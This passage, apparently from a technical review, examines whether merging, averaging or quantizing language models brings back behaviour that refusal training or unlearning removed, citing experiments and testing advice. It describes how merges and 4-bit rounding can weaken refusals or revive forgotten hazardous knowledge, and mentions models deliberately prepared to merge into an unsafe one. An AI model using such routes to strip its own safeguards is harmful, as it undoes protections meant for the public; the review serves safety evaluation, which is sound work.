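Running the same judge on the branches' reruns also helps, because its false alarms then count towards both of the rates being subtracted. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on every model's replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It tested four judges on replies that several attacks had drawn from four models, and the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which attack was used on which model. On average they did little better than chance. That average understates their accuracy on plain refusals, because people labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy cases.

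Judges are worse at deciding whether a reply is harmful than at recognising refusals. In *PowerBench* (2026), most annotators marked 6 of 60 replies as harmful and the judge marked none, although it was about as reliable as the annotators on refusals. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) recognised refusals almost perfectly but reported harm too often. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), the share of harmless conversations that judges flagged ranged from 3% to 90% across 20 models and settings. So where possible, judges should decide whether the model refused, and people should assess how harmful an answer is.

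Using a panel of judges helps only partly, because the judges can all make the same mistakes. Three judges in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) agreed on 87.2% of replies, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

### Other prompts and other versions

If the branches unlearned the subject, the tester should measure knowledge rather than count refusals, for example with multiple-choice questions about the chemistry, where guessing among four options scores 25%. If the ancestor scores 70%, both branches score 26% and the merged model scores 45%, part of the knowledge has returned, even when the merged model refuses every direct request. The questions should cover the substance of the removed material as well as its wording, because a model can lose the wording first, as Cheng and Amiri found.

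Rephrasings and other languages matter because the two teams will have trained on different prompts. Both branches may refuse a blunt request in English while only one refuses it in Spanish or as part of a story, and in those cases only one branch contributes a removal to the merge. Ten versions of a request are not ten independent prompts, however. With 90 requests in ten versions each, the margin on 3.0% could be as wide as 3.5 points instead of 1.1 if the model always treats all versions of a request alike. The judge also needs checking in each language, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges' consistency varies by language.

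A model that refuses everything would pass every refusal test, so the prompts should include harmless ones on neighbouring subjects. For these, the three-way rule applies in reverse, so if the ancestor and both branches explain how to store pesticides safely, the merged model must too. Adding two refusal deltas in full could plausibly cause over-refusal, because it applies much the same correction twice. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a refusal rate means little without harmless prompts for comparison. It tested AI agents on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Across 16 set-ups, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and many set-ups refused routine tasks at least about as often as hazardous ones.

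The tester should also try several merge coefficients, since the safe range can differ between pairs of branches, as it did in the toy models. If the engineer then picks the coefficient with the fewest failures, its good score will be partly luck, so the tester should retest the chosen merge on new prompts.

Finally, the tests have to cover the version that users will get. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization), which can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less but could change 5% or more of the answers. Singh later collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, both models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. A merged model that passes at full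 precision therefore needs the whole test again after compression, compared against the branches in the form that passed their own safety tests.

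## Experiments in which only one branch had removed the behaviour

When only one branch has removed a behaviour, merging the weights can partly undo the removal. Several groups have measured how much of the removal remains, usually by merging a model that refuses harmful requests with one that often answers them.

### A safe assistant merged with a less safe specialist

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe were the first tests of safety in merged language models. They paired general assistants with specialists, using public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct and MAmmoTH-2, a science and maths model, and the other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model.

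Each model replied to 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions. LLaMA-Guard-2, a classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe, and the safety score is the percentage labelled safe.

They merged each pair with TIES, with DARE followed by TIES, and with SLERP, which interpolates between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. For each method, they tried a grid of settings and kept the merge with the best accuracy in the specialist's subject. They then used a search program called EvoMM to choose the settings. It starts with a batch of random coefficients, builds and scores a merged model for each, and draws the next batch close to the best ones.

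| Model | How the settings were chosen | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Specialist alone | | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| TIES | grid, best subject accuracy | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| TIES | search on subject questions | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| TIES | search on subject questions and refusals | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| SLERP | grid, best subject accuracy | 75.1 | 82.3 |
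| SLERP | search on subject questions | 71.9 | 86.0 |
| SLERP | search on subject questions and refusals | 77.6 | 90.7 |

(DARE followed by TIES came within about one point of TIES alone in every case.)

OpenBioLLM was far less safe than MAmmoTH, yet it did less damage. With TIES and the grid, the Mistral merge's safety score fell by 70% of the gap between its two parents, while the Llama merge's fell by only 17%. The specialist's own safety score was a poor guide to the safety of the merge. The paper's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, fits the Mistral pair much better than the Llama pair.

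Searching on subject questions alone usually reduced safety, except with SLERP on the Llama pair. The TIES merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH fell to 61.6, below both parents. Dilution probably doesn't fully explain this, because diluting the assistant's refusals should leave the merge's score between those of its parents. When Hammoud and colleagues added a third model, WizardMath, the same kind of search produced a merge that scored 49.1, although the least safe of its three parents scored 65.0. They also tested a public seven-model merge with more than 3,000 downloads. It scored 53.0, while its parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0.

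The questions used in the search, which the models had generated themselves, may have contributed to the problem. When the researchers instead used 1,000 real benchmark questions for the Llama pair, the TIES merge scored 89.7, about the same as with the grid. So tuning for a subject does not have to reduce safety, even if nobody measures safety during the search.

None of these experiments removed the behaviour in a controlled way. The specialists differ from the assistants in much more than refusal training, so a low score could mean that merging diluted the assistant's refusals or that the specialist's delta counteracted them. Oddly, the set-up also treats the assistant itself as the ancestor and measures the specialist's delta from it. That makes the specialist the only branch with an edit, so by the rules for merging text, the merge should keep the specialist's unsafe behaviour.

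### Tuning the coefficients for refusals as well

The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to treat refusing as one more skill to tune for. An uncensored model writes 1,000 harmful questions, and every model in the merge answers them. LLaMA-Guard-2 picks out the refusals, and one refusal to each question, chosen at random, becomes the target answer. EvoMM then looks for the settings that minimise

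loss on refusals + 0.3 · loss on subject questions

This raised the Llama merge to 96.0, less than two points below Llama itself, with almost no change in biomedical accuracy (73.6%, against 74.1% with the grid). The Mistral merge reached 78.1, better than any setting found without refusal data but still 13.4 points below Mistral. In the merge of three models, DARE followed by TIES rose from 48.3 to 81.1.

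Raising the factor that balances the two losses from 0.3 to 1 lowered the Llama merge's score to 88.9 and did not improve its subject accuracy. LM-Cocktail, a simpler method that computes each coefficient from a formula instead of searching for it, gained only 1.5 to 3 points from the refusal data.

The search changes only the coefficients and a few settings, such as how much to trim, so it can find a safer mixture of the parents only if at least one parent is already safe. The same classifier selected the refusals and graded the final models, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. The test prompts came from a different source than the questions used for tuning, though.

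### Merging a model back toward its ancestor

Merging a branch with its own ancestor isolates dilution. The ancestor has no delta, so there is nothing for the branch's delta to interfere with, and a linear merge just keeps a share λ of it:

W = W₀ + λ·Δ₁

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended assistant models with their base models for a reason unrelated to removals. Instruction tuning, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, tends to make it overconfident. Blending the assistant with its base model reduces the overconfidence and often improves accuracy. Hu and colleagues mainly used SLERP, which follows nearly the same path as the formula when the two models are close.

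They also ran two safety tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. ToxiGen concerns toxic statements about minority groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, such as information useful for making weapons, and a lower score is safer.

| Share of the tuning kept (λ) | Gemma, toxicity safety | Gemma, hazardous knowledge | Qwen, toxicity safety | Qwen, hazardous knowledge |
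|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

When the base model was given just 10% of the weight (λ = 0.9), Gemma lost about two thirds of the toxicity safety that tuning had added, and Qwen lost all of it. A test of usefulness would not have revealed this loss, because Gemma still followed 76.2% of the instructions in a standard test at that setting, compared with 77.1% for the fully tuned model. Hu and colleagues suggest λ = 0.5 as a good default for accuracy, but at that setting Gemma's toxicity score is almost the same as the base model's.

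Gemma's score is 43.2 for the base model and for the merges with λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The identical scores suggest that the test has a floor, perhaps because the model gives much the same answer to every item. The overall drop is too large to be explained this way, but the sharp drop between λ = 0.9 and 1 may be partly due to the test.

Hu and colleagues argue that a merge of this kind is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't quite support this, because all nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points worse than the base model on toxicity, though the differences are small enough to be noise. The argument also leaves out usefulness. A merge that follows instructions nearly as well as the assistant but has lost most of its safeguards could do more harm than a base model that follows them poorly.

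Merging barely changed the hazardous-knowledge scores because instruction tuning had never removed that knowledge. The Gemma assistant scored 56.4 and its base model 56.2. The assistant's restraint does come from instruction tuning, so it weakens as merging shrinks the weight changes that tuning made (the delta). The hazardous-knowledge results don't show whether unlearning would survive a merge, because neither model had undergone it.

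*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) found that merging a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from made attacks succeed less often.

### Large and small removals

Averaging can also leave a removal almost intact. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) started from Gemma-3-1B, which refused 28.7% of a set of prompts designed to get around refusals. They trained one branch to refuse such prompts and another to grade medical prompts by harmfulness. The first branch refused 88.0% and the second 0.8%.

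Merging them with equal weights gave refusal rates of 81.1% to 85.3%, depending on the method, so half of the refusal delta was evidently enough to keep the model refusing. But grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to 12.9% at best.

The difference in the deltas' sizes explains at least part of the imbalance. Their directions don't explain it, because they were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.011). The refusal branch had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading branch on about 9,000, and the refusal delta was four to five times as large in every layer. When two branches move a weight in opposite directions, TIES resolves the conflict in favour of the larger change, which came from the refusal branch in 73.5% of these cases.

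Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal branch on only 9,000 examples and merged again.

| Model | Refusal rate, 262,000 examples | Refusal rate, 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal branch alone | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Average | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE followed by TIES | 85.3% | 29.2% |

Every merging method now undid more of the removal, and DARE followed by TIES returned the refusal rate to about the ancestor's level. According to the researchers, random dropping deleted too many of the refusal changes, which were now smaller. A different random draw might have given a better or worse result.

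The retrained branch also refused less often on its own, so the experiment changed two things at once. Rescaling the original deltas to the same size before merging would separate them, but the researchers leave that for later work. The grading branch is also a slightly odd choice for the merge because it had learned to answer with a grade. Many of its failures to refuse were therefore probably harmless grades rather than dangerous answers.

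Dilution gets worse as the number of branches grows, since an average of five models keeps only a fifth of each delta. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five adapters for Qwen 3.5 models of three sizes, on maths, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They merged all five at each of eight training lengths, from a quarter to five times the usual length, and measured how often the merged model refused harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives the highest refusal rate across the eight lengths.

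| Method | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 8.5% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 10.0% | 30.5% | 50.0% |
| TIES | 24.0% | 36.0% | 68.5% |
| DARE followed by TIES | 23.5% | 45.5% | 61.5% |

Simple averaging did worst at every size. TIES can apply a change in full even when only one branch made it, which probably accounts for some of its lead. Kozodoi and colleagues don't report refusal rates for the original models or for the safety adapter alone, so their results rank the methods but don't show how much of the removal each one lost.

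Training every adapter for longer had opposite effects on different merging methods. At five times the usual training length, the largest model refused only 6.0% of requests after averaging, compared with 64.0% after TIES. The loss barriers between the adapters also rose with longer training, so dilution is probably not the only cause of the averaged model's low refusal rate.

They also tested greedy soup, a method that adds one adapter at a time and keeps it only if a validation score improves. Its refusal rates were about as low as those of simple averaging. The score measured accuracy, and choosing a merge by accuracy can leave out the safety adapter entirely, as well as dilute its effect.

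The starting model matters too. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 120 merges. Harmful answers rose steadily with the merging coefficient of a branch stripped of its refusals, but a maths branch raised them only on the starting model with the weakest safety training of the three tested.

### Reasoning traces that come back

Some language models write out their reasoning between special tags before they answer, and developers may want to train this behaviour away for products that should show only the answer. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, studied whether the behaviour returns after a merge. It is harmless, but the set-up resembles one in which only one branch has removed a behaviour.

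Zou trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B on medical data. One learned from domain text and the other from instructions with answers, which was meant to suppress the traces. The merge was

W = W₀ + α·Δ(domain) + (1 − α)·Δ(instruction)

with α set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. As the domain adapter's share rose, the model began to write out its reasoning again, even when the prompt forbade it. It also followed instructions less well, while its domain knowledge held steady or improved. The decline was uneven along the way, so a merge with less of the domain adapter was not always the better one.

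This is what dilution would look like, but the design can't isolate it because the coefficients sum to one, so each step that adds more of the domain adapter also takes away some of the instruction adapter. A sweep that held the instruction adapter at full strength would show whether the domain adapter brings the traces back by itself. Zou found that the domain adapter's changes were larger than the instruction adapter's across the layers. Choudhary and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance, but in Zou's experiment the larger changes came from the branch that hadn't removed the behaviour.

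The headline 3- to 15-fold increase in traces after merging comes from comparing the domain adapter alone (α = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (α = 0), neither of which is a merge. A model without the instruction adapter would be expected to lack what that adapter had taught, so the increase is weak evidence about blending the two.

Another problem is that the medical training data may contain written-out reasoning, as Zou acknowledges. The domain adapter could then have taught the habit instead of reviving it.

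To find where in the network the conflict lies, Zou compared a model's internal activations under an ordinary prompt and under one that prohibited reasoning. The activations were almost the same in the early layers (a similarity above 0.98) and diverged in the last 6 to 10. Simple classifiers trained on those late layers could predict whether the model was about to write out its reasoning. Merging plausibly disturbs the same layers, but the experiment did not test this, because it compared two prompts and not a merged model with its branches.

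Zou surveyed eight further models without merging or fine-tuning them. One of them, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its reasoning in 1% to 2% of replies when politely told not to, and in 64% to 72% when a sterner prompt named the forbidden tags. A change in wording can therefore have a larger effect than many merges.

### Image models that each forgot a different class

The clearest case of a behaviour staying removed after a merge, when only one branch had removed it, comes from the image model CLIP. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a standard set of small photographs in ten classes to make one copy of the model forget ships and another forget airplanes, then merged the two copies.

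| Model | Accuracy on ships | Accuracy on airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1% | 81.5% |
| Copy that forgot ships | 0.0% | 78.5% |
| Copy that forgot airplanes | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Merge | 10.0% | 10.0% |

For each of the two classes, one branch had removed the ability to recognise it and the other had kept most of that ability. The merge scored 10% on both classes, the same as guessing among ten classes. With a third copy that had forgotten cats, the merge scored between 1.9% and 5.7% on the three forgotten classes.

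Another of their experiments suggests why. They blended a copy that had forgotten airplanes with the original model, whose accuracy on airplanes was 69.2%, and varied the original's share of the weights:

| Share of the original model | Accuracy on airplanes | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 42.7% |
| 0.7 | 12.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 68.8% | 78.7% |

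Half of the forgetting delta was enough to keep airplanes forgotten, and so was about a third. The ability came back almost completely as the other branch's share rose from 0.7 to 0.9. The copy's accuracy on airplanes had been zero, well below chance, so it had learned to avoid the label "airplane" as well as losing the ability to recognise one. The removal could therefore be weakened somewhat before the label returned.

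Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to forget only the airplanes in that set of photographs, and their models still recognised airplanes in a different collection nearly as well as before. The removal that survived merging is therefore closer to a refusal than to a loss of knowledge, and "forgot" overstates it. Image classification is also far simpler than conversation, where a user can keep rephrasing a request.

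### When dilution undoes a removal

Several of these experiments gave half of the weight to the branch that had removed the behaviour, which allows a rough comparison of how much of each removal remained after merging. In the table below, the share kept is the difference between the merged model's score and the ancestor's, divided by the difference between that branch's score and the ancestor's.

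| Removal | Ancestor | Branch | Merge at half weight | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity safety, Gemma-3-12B | 43.2 | 86.4 | 43.3 | about 0% |
| Toxicity safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 82.8 | 58.5 | none |
| Refusals, Gemma-3-1B, 9,000 examples | 28.7 | 77.0 | 58.8 | 62% |
| Refusals, Gemma-3-1B, 262,000 examples | 28.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 88% |
| Forgetting airplanes, CLIP | 69.2 | about 0 | 2.4 | 97% |

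The tests are too different for the exact percentages to mean much, but they show that halving a delta can leave a removal nearly intact or wipe it out, because behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights. The most important factor seems to be how far the branch went beyond what the removal needed. The CLIP branch went well beyond what forgetting needed, whereas the two assistants lost all or most of their toxicity safety after the first tenth.

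Dilution is therefore most likely when the removal was barely strong enough, when the merge averages many branches, or when the other branches' deltas are much larger. It is least likely when the removal was the branch's main training goal and its delta is large compared with the others. TIES often preserves a removal made in only one branch better than averaging does, but in the Mistral pair it still lost most of the removal's effect.

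An engineer can check for dilution before merging by scaling the safe branch's delta by its merge coefficient, adding it to the ancestor and running the safety tests on the result. This requires no training. If the unsafe behaviour returns in this test, a plain weighted merge will probably show it too, unless the other branches happen to suppress it. If it doesn't, dilution alone should not bring it back in the merge, though the other branches' deltas still might.

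## Experiments in which every branch had removed the behaviour

In the nerve-agent example, both teams had trained the dangerous answers away before the engineer averaged their models. There is little direct evidence about this case. No published study seems to have counted the prompts that both branches refuse but the merged model answers, even though the experiment would need only two fine-tuning runs, a merge and the behavioural three-way test.

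*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that deliberately prepared models can each pass safety tests and still merge into an unsafe one. This proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ordinary merges of five fine-tuned language models, in all ten possible pairs. The merged models complied with almost none of a standard set of plainly harmful requests. This result is less informative about whether removed behaviour can return, because the models' common ancestor already refused such requests and the branches had no unsafe behaviour to remove.

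Unlearning offers better evidence, because several groups have merged models that had forgotten the same material.

### Two models that unlearned the same documents

The closest test is an entry in SemEval-2025 Task 4, a competition in making language models forget. The organisers supplied OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and some real documents. Teams had to make it forget some of these documents and retain the rest. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two adapters to forget the same documents and merged them with TIES. Their entry placed second among 26 teams.

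Both adapters used training objectives with the same three parts. Negative preference optimization (NPO) made the model less likely to produce the documents it should forget. Ordinary training on the other documents helped it keep them, and a penalty discouraged it from changing its predictions on those documents. The three parts had weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for branch 1, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for branch 2. As a result, branch 1 forgot too strongly and branch 2 too weakly.

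| Model | Task score | Privacy attack | Privacy score | General knowledge | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Branch 2 | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| TIES merge | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.480 | 0.806 |

The task score combines sentence completion and question answering, and it is higher when a model both forgets what it should and keeps the rest. The privacy attack uses the model's loss to infer whether a document was in its training data, and a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Branch 2's result of 0.818 means that its loss still tends to be lower on the documents it was supposed to forget than on documents it was not trained on. Branch 1's result of 0.022 means that its loss on the documents it was supposed to forget is so high that an attacker can identify them by picking the documents with the highest loss.

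The TIES merge's task score was almost as good as branch 1's. Its score on the privacy attack was between those of the two branches and very close to the ideal, so there is no sign that the forgotten documents came back.

This was an easy case, though. The two branches used the same method, data and random seed, so their deltas were probably much more alike than those of two separate teams would be. Branch 2 had only partly removed the material. Xu and colleagues also set TIES to keep 80% of each delta's entries instead of the default 20%. They suspect that keeping only 60% discarded changes needed to retain knowledge, which made the merged model forget too much. That fits the theoretical expectation that trimming does little to weaken a removal that was the branch's main purpose.

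The forgetting also impaired the system's answers to unrelated questions. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it output a string of sixes. It scored 0.35 on 50 common-knowledge questions, compared with 0.88 for the original model. A model that answers with repeated digits will not reproduce the forgotten documents, but it may still hold some of the knowledge in them.

### Why the aggregate score cannot show reintroduction

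Xu and colleagues also tried other ways of merging the same two branches, but reported only the aggregate score for each:

| Merging method | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.244 |
| DARE, then linear | 0.440 |
| Trimming by size | 0.558 |
| DARE, then TIES | 0.561 |
| TIES | 0.806 |

The linear merge scored about half as much as either branch. It would be tempting to conclude that averaging two models that had forgotten the documents produced one that remembered them. The aggregate can't show this, because it is the plain mean of three different things:

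(task score + privacy score + general knowledge) / 3

For the linear merge, the three add up to 0.732. The general-knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so even a model that knows nothing scores about 0.25. The task score can therefore have been at most about 0.48, which is below both branches. Something clearly went wrong, but the task score has the same ambiguity as the aggregate. It is a harmonic mean, which one low component can drag down. Suppose that it had just two components, one for forgetting and one for keeping. A model that forgot everything it should but kept only 30% of the rest would score

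2 · 1 · 0.3 / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.46

A model that kept everything it was meant to keep, plus 70% of what it should have forgotten, would also score 0.46. The first model is damaged but safe, whereas the removal has failed in the second.

The privacy score can also outweigh the other scores in the aggregate. When the organisers evaluated the TIES system on unreleased documents, its task score was 0.944, almost the same as in the team's local test. But its aggregate fell from 0.806 to 0.487, almost entirely because its privacy score fell from 0.997 to 0.048.

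Dilution is an unlikely explanation for the linear result, since averaging two similar deltas should preserve most of what they share. It is even less likely because applying DARE before averaging raised the score from 0.244 to 0.440, although DARE leaves the expected delta unchanged. The problem may be how the software averaged the adapters. If it averaged their thin matrices separately, each branch's own delta would have had a weight of only a quarter, although the shared random seed should have made the mismatched terms less harmful than usual. Separate scores for the forgotten and kept documents would show whether the removal failed.

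### Other averages of unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri come closer to measuring reintroduction. On one of their paths between two unlearned models, an intermediate model retains more of the unlearned material than either of those two, which is a partial reintroduction.

The peaks were small when both models had used the same training method, even an unusual one. They averaged 2.2 when both had seen their examples in a planned order and 1.2 when both had used an optimizer that takes curvature into account, compared with more than 8 when only one had done so. Using the same method for both branches therefore seems to matter more than which method it is. Averaged over the whole path, the excess was at most 2.0 in any of these comparisons, so the bad stretches must have been short or shallow. Material that was harder to forget produced a higher peak, 18.5 compared with 10.3 for easy material.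 Some of these paths were curved, so the figures don't directly show what a plain average of the two models would produce.

The researchers averaged several unlearned models into one, using the two ends of a path and three points between them. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber-security knowledge, this model scored 21.5%. A model unlearned with NPO scored 24.1%, and the score before unlearning appears to have been 63.7%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the averaged model showed no sign of the forgotten knowledge. The removal was also markedly more robust in the averaged model when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which tends to bring back forgotten material.

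Straight lines between models that had used different unlearning methods gave mixed results. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly on the unwanted text, connected smoothly to all the others on forgetting. But gradient ascent used alone tends to badly damage the whole model, and an even mix with a badly damaged model may well be enough to keep the text forgotten. NPO and a simplified version of it preserved similar knowledge but handled the forgotten material differently. Most methods also failed to connect smoothly to a model retrained without the unwanted data. If that carries over to merging, it might not be safe to merge a branch that unlearned something dangerous with one that never learned it.

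Along one path, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge stayed nearly constant, but the privacy score ranged from −100 to 100, where 0 is ideal. A merged model can therefore match both branches on recall and still reveal much more about which texts were in its training data.

### What averaging keeps and loses

Other experiments have tested more generally what survives when researchers average two models. In an early example, *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) taught language models known shortcuts and checked whether these survived merging. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted special tokens into some of the reviews so that a simple rule about the tokens revealed the label. For example, one rule depended on which token was present, and another on the order of two tokens.

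When two models had learned different rules, their average still classified reviews well but lost both rules. When the models had one rule in common and one each of their own, the average kept the common rule with a small drop in accuracy and mostly lost the others. An average of six models, each with a different rule, lost almost all of the rules and classified ordinary reviews better than any of the six. Zaman and colleagues also found that the models generally relied on similar weights for shared abilities and different weights for unshared ones.

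Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, found the same pattern in a small image model. Before fine-tuning, the model classified photographs into 100 classes with about 61% accuracy. They then trained branches on photographs in which the colour or noise pattern of a small corner patch revealed the class, and averaged pairs of branches, giving each branch equal weight.

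| What the branches learned | Accuracy of branch 1 with a coloured patch | Accuracy of the average with a coloured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned the colours | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| One learned the colours, the other the noise patterns | 98.6% | 65.0% |

In the second row, the average was not much better than the ancestor. When the researchers instead started training the second branch from the first, so that the two shared more of their training, the average reached 79.7%.

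These branches had learned something new, whereas a removal suppresses something the ancestor could already do. But weight arithmetic treats both as deltas from the ancestor's weights, and a merged model that loses a delta returns to the ancestor's behaviour. It would classify the photographs with the ancestor's 61% accuracy, and in the nerve-agent example it would give the instructions.

### When two removals use the same or different internal changes

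This paragraph is inference, since nobody has tested it on refusals. If two branches remove a behaviour through roughly the same internal change, averaging should preserve the removal, as it preserved the shared rules and the shared colours. If they remove it through different changes, the average keeps only half of each, and whether the behaviour stays removed depends on whether the two halves together are enough to suppress it.

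Averaging branches that have each removed an unsafe behaviour may bring some of it back. In the toy model whose unsafe score is the product of two weights, each branch set a different weight to zero. Averaging the branches left each weight at half its original value, and the score at a quarter. More branches make this worse. If the score is the product of three weights and three branches each set a different one to zero, the average leaves each weight at two thirds of its original value, and the score at (2/3)³, or about 30%.

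Zaman and colleagues trained one model on a rule about which token was present, and another on a narrower rule that applied only when a third token was also present. Both models scored perfectly on a test of the narrower rule, because the broader rule gives the same answers there. When the researchers interpolated between the models, accuracy on the token tests dipped as one rule gave way to the other. They say that interpolation seems hardly to matter on the test both models pass, but that each rule on its own declines. So two models with the same behaviour but different mechanisms can lose a little of that behaviour when averaged, though in this experiment they lost much less than models whose behaviour differed.

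Some evidence suggests that the changes made by separate removals overlap quite a lot. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trained separate adapters to remove different material from models that handle both images and text. The researchers then merged all the adapters except one and tested the result on the missing adapter's material. If the removals had been independent, the original behaviour should largely have returned, but the researchers concluded that the other adapters had partly removed that material too. Two adapters that target the same material should overlap even more.

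*NegMerge* (2024) is further evidence for this. It merges several deltas aimed at the same unlearning target by keeping changes only to the weights that every delta moved in the same direction, and setting the other changes to zero. This improved unlearning in image classifiers, so much of the unlearning seems to come from the changes on which the deltas agree.

Merging worked less well when the branches had removed less similar material. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) combined adapters that had unlearned biology, cyber security and the Harry Potter books. Most simple merges unlearned these subjects poorly. Adding the deltas in full did remove them, but badly damaged the model's other abilities. The poor unlearning is mainly due to dilution, because only one adapter had removed each subject. When the adapters had unlearned very similar material, averaging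 and TIES mainly damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

If two teams teach the same ancestor model to decline, using similar data and methods, averaging their models is therefore probably fairly safe. The risk should be higher if one team taught refusals and the other used unlearning to remove the chemistry knowledge, or if they worked from very different prompts. Adding the deltas in full, instead of averaging them, can overshoot when the two changes are identical.

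### Rounding can undo unlearning

If two branches made different changes to remove the behaviour, averaging them halves each change, and the removal has to still work at half strength. Nobody has measured this for many kinds of removal, but researchers have studied quantization in more detail, which also disturbs the weights slightly by rounding each one.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits changed little. Two more careful rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave much the same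 results at 4 bits as simple rounding.

They explain the result by the size of the rounding steps. With N bits, the step is

step = largest weight / 2^(N − 1)

If the largest weight is 200, the step between rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, which erases the change, but at 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, which preserves most of it. Unlearning usually makes only small changes, because developers choose low learning rates to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so many weights round to the same 4-bit values as if the model had never unlearned anything.

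Later results on the same benchmark are less alarming. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with its own unlearned models. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the text of the Harry Potter novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Unlearning method | Zhang and colleagues, full precision | 4 bits | Abitante and colleagues, full precision | 4 bits |
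|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 94.8 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on text to keep | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for other changes | 13.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, with training on text to keep | 0.4 | 66.0 | 54.6 | 41.2 |
| NPO, with a penalty for other changes | 12.4 | 70.9 | 51.4 | 38.7 |

For this text, Abitante and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the results as consistent with the earlier failure. Models that had lost the novels' wording did not recover it when rounded to 4 bits. Models unlearned with NPO had kept about half of the wording before rounding, and rounding lowered their score. Rounding can undo unlearning almost completely, but it doesn't always do so. The two groups tuned their unlearning separately, so the most likely explanation is that some removals withstand rounding better than others.

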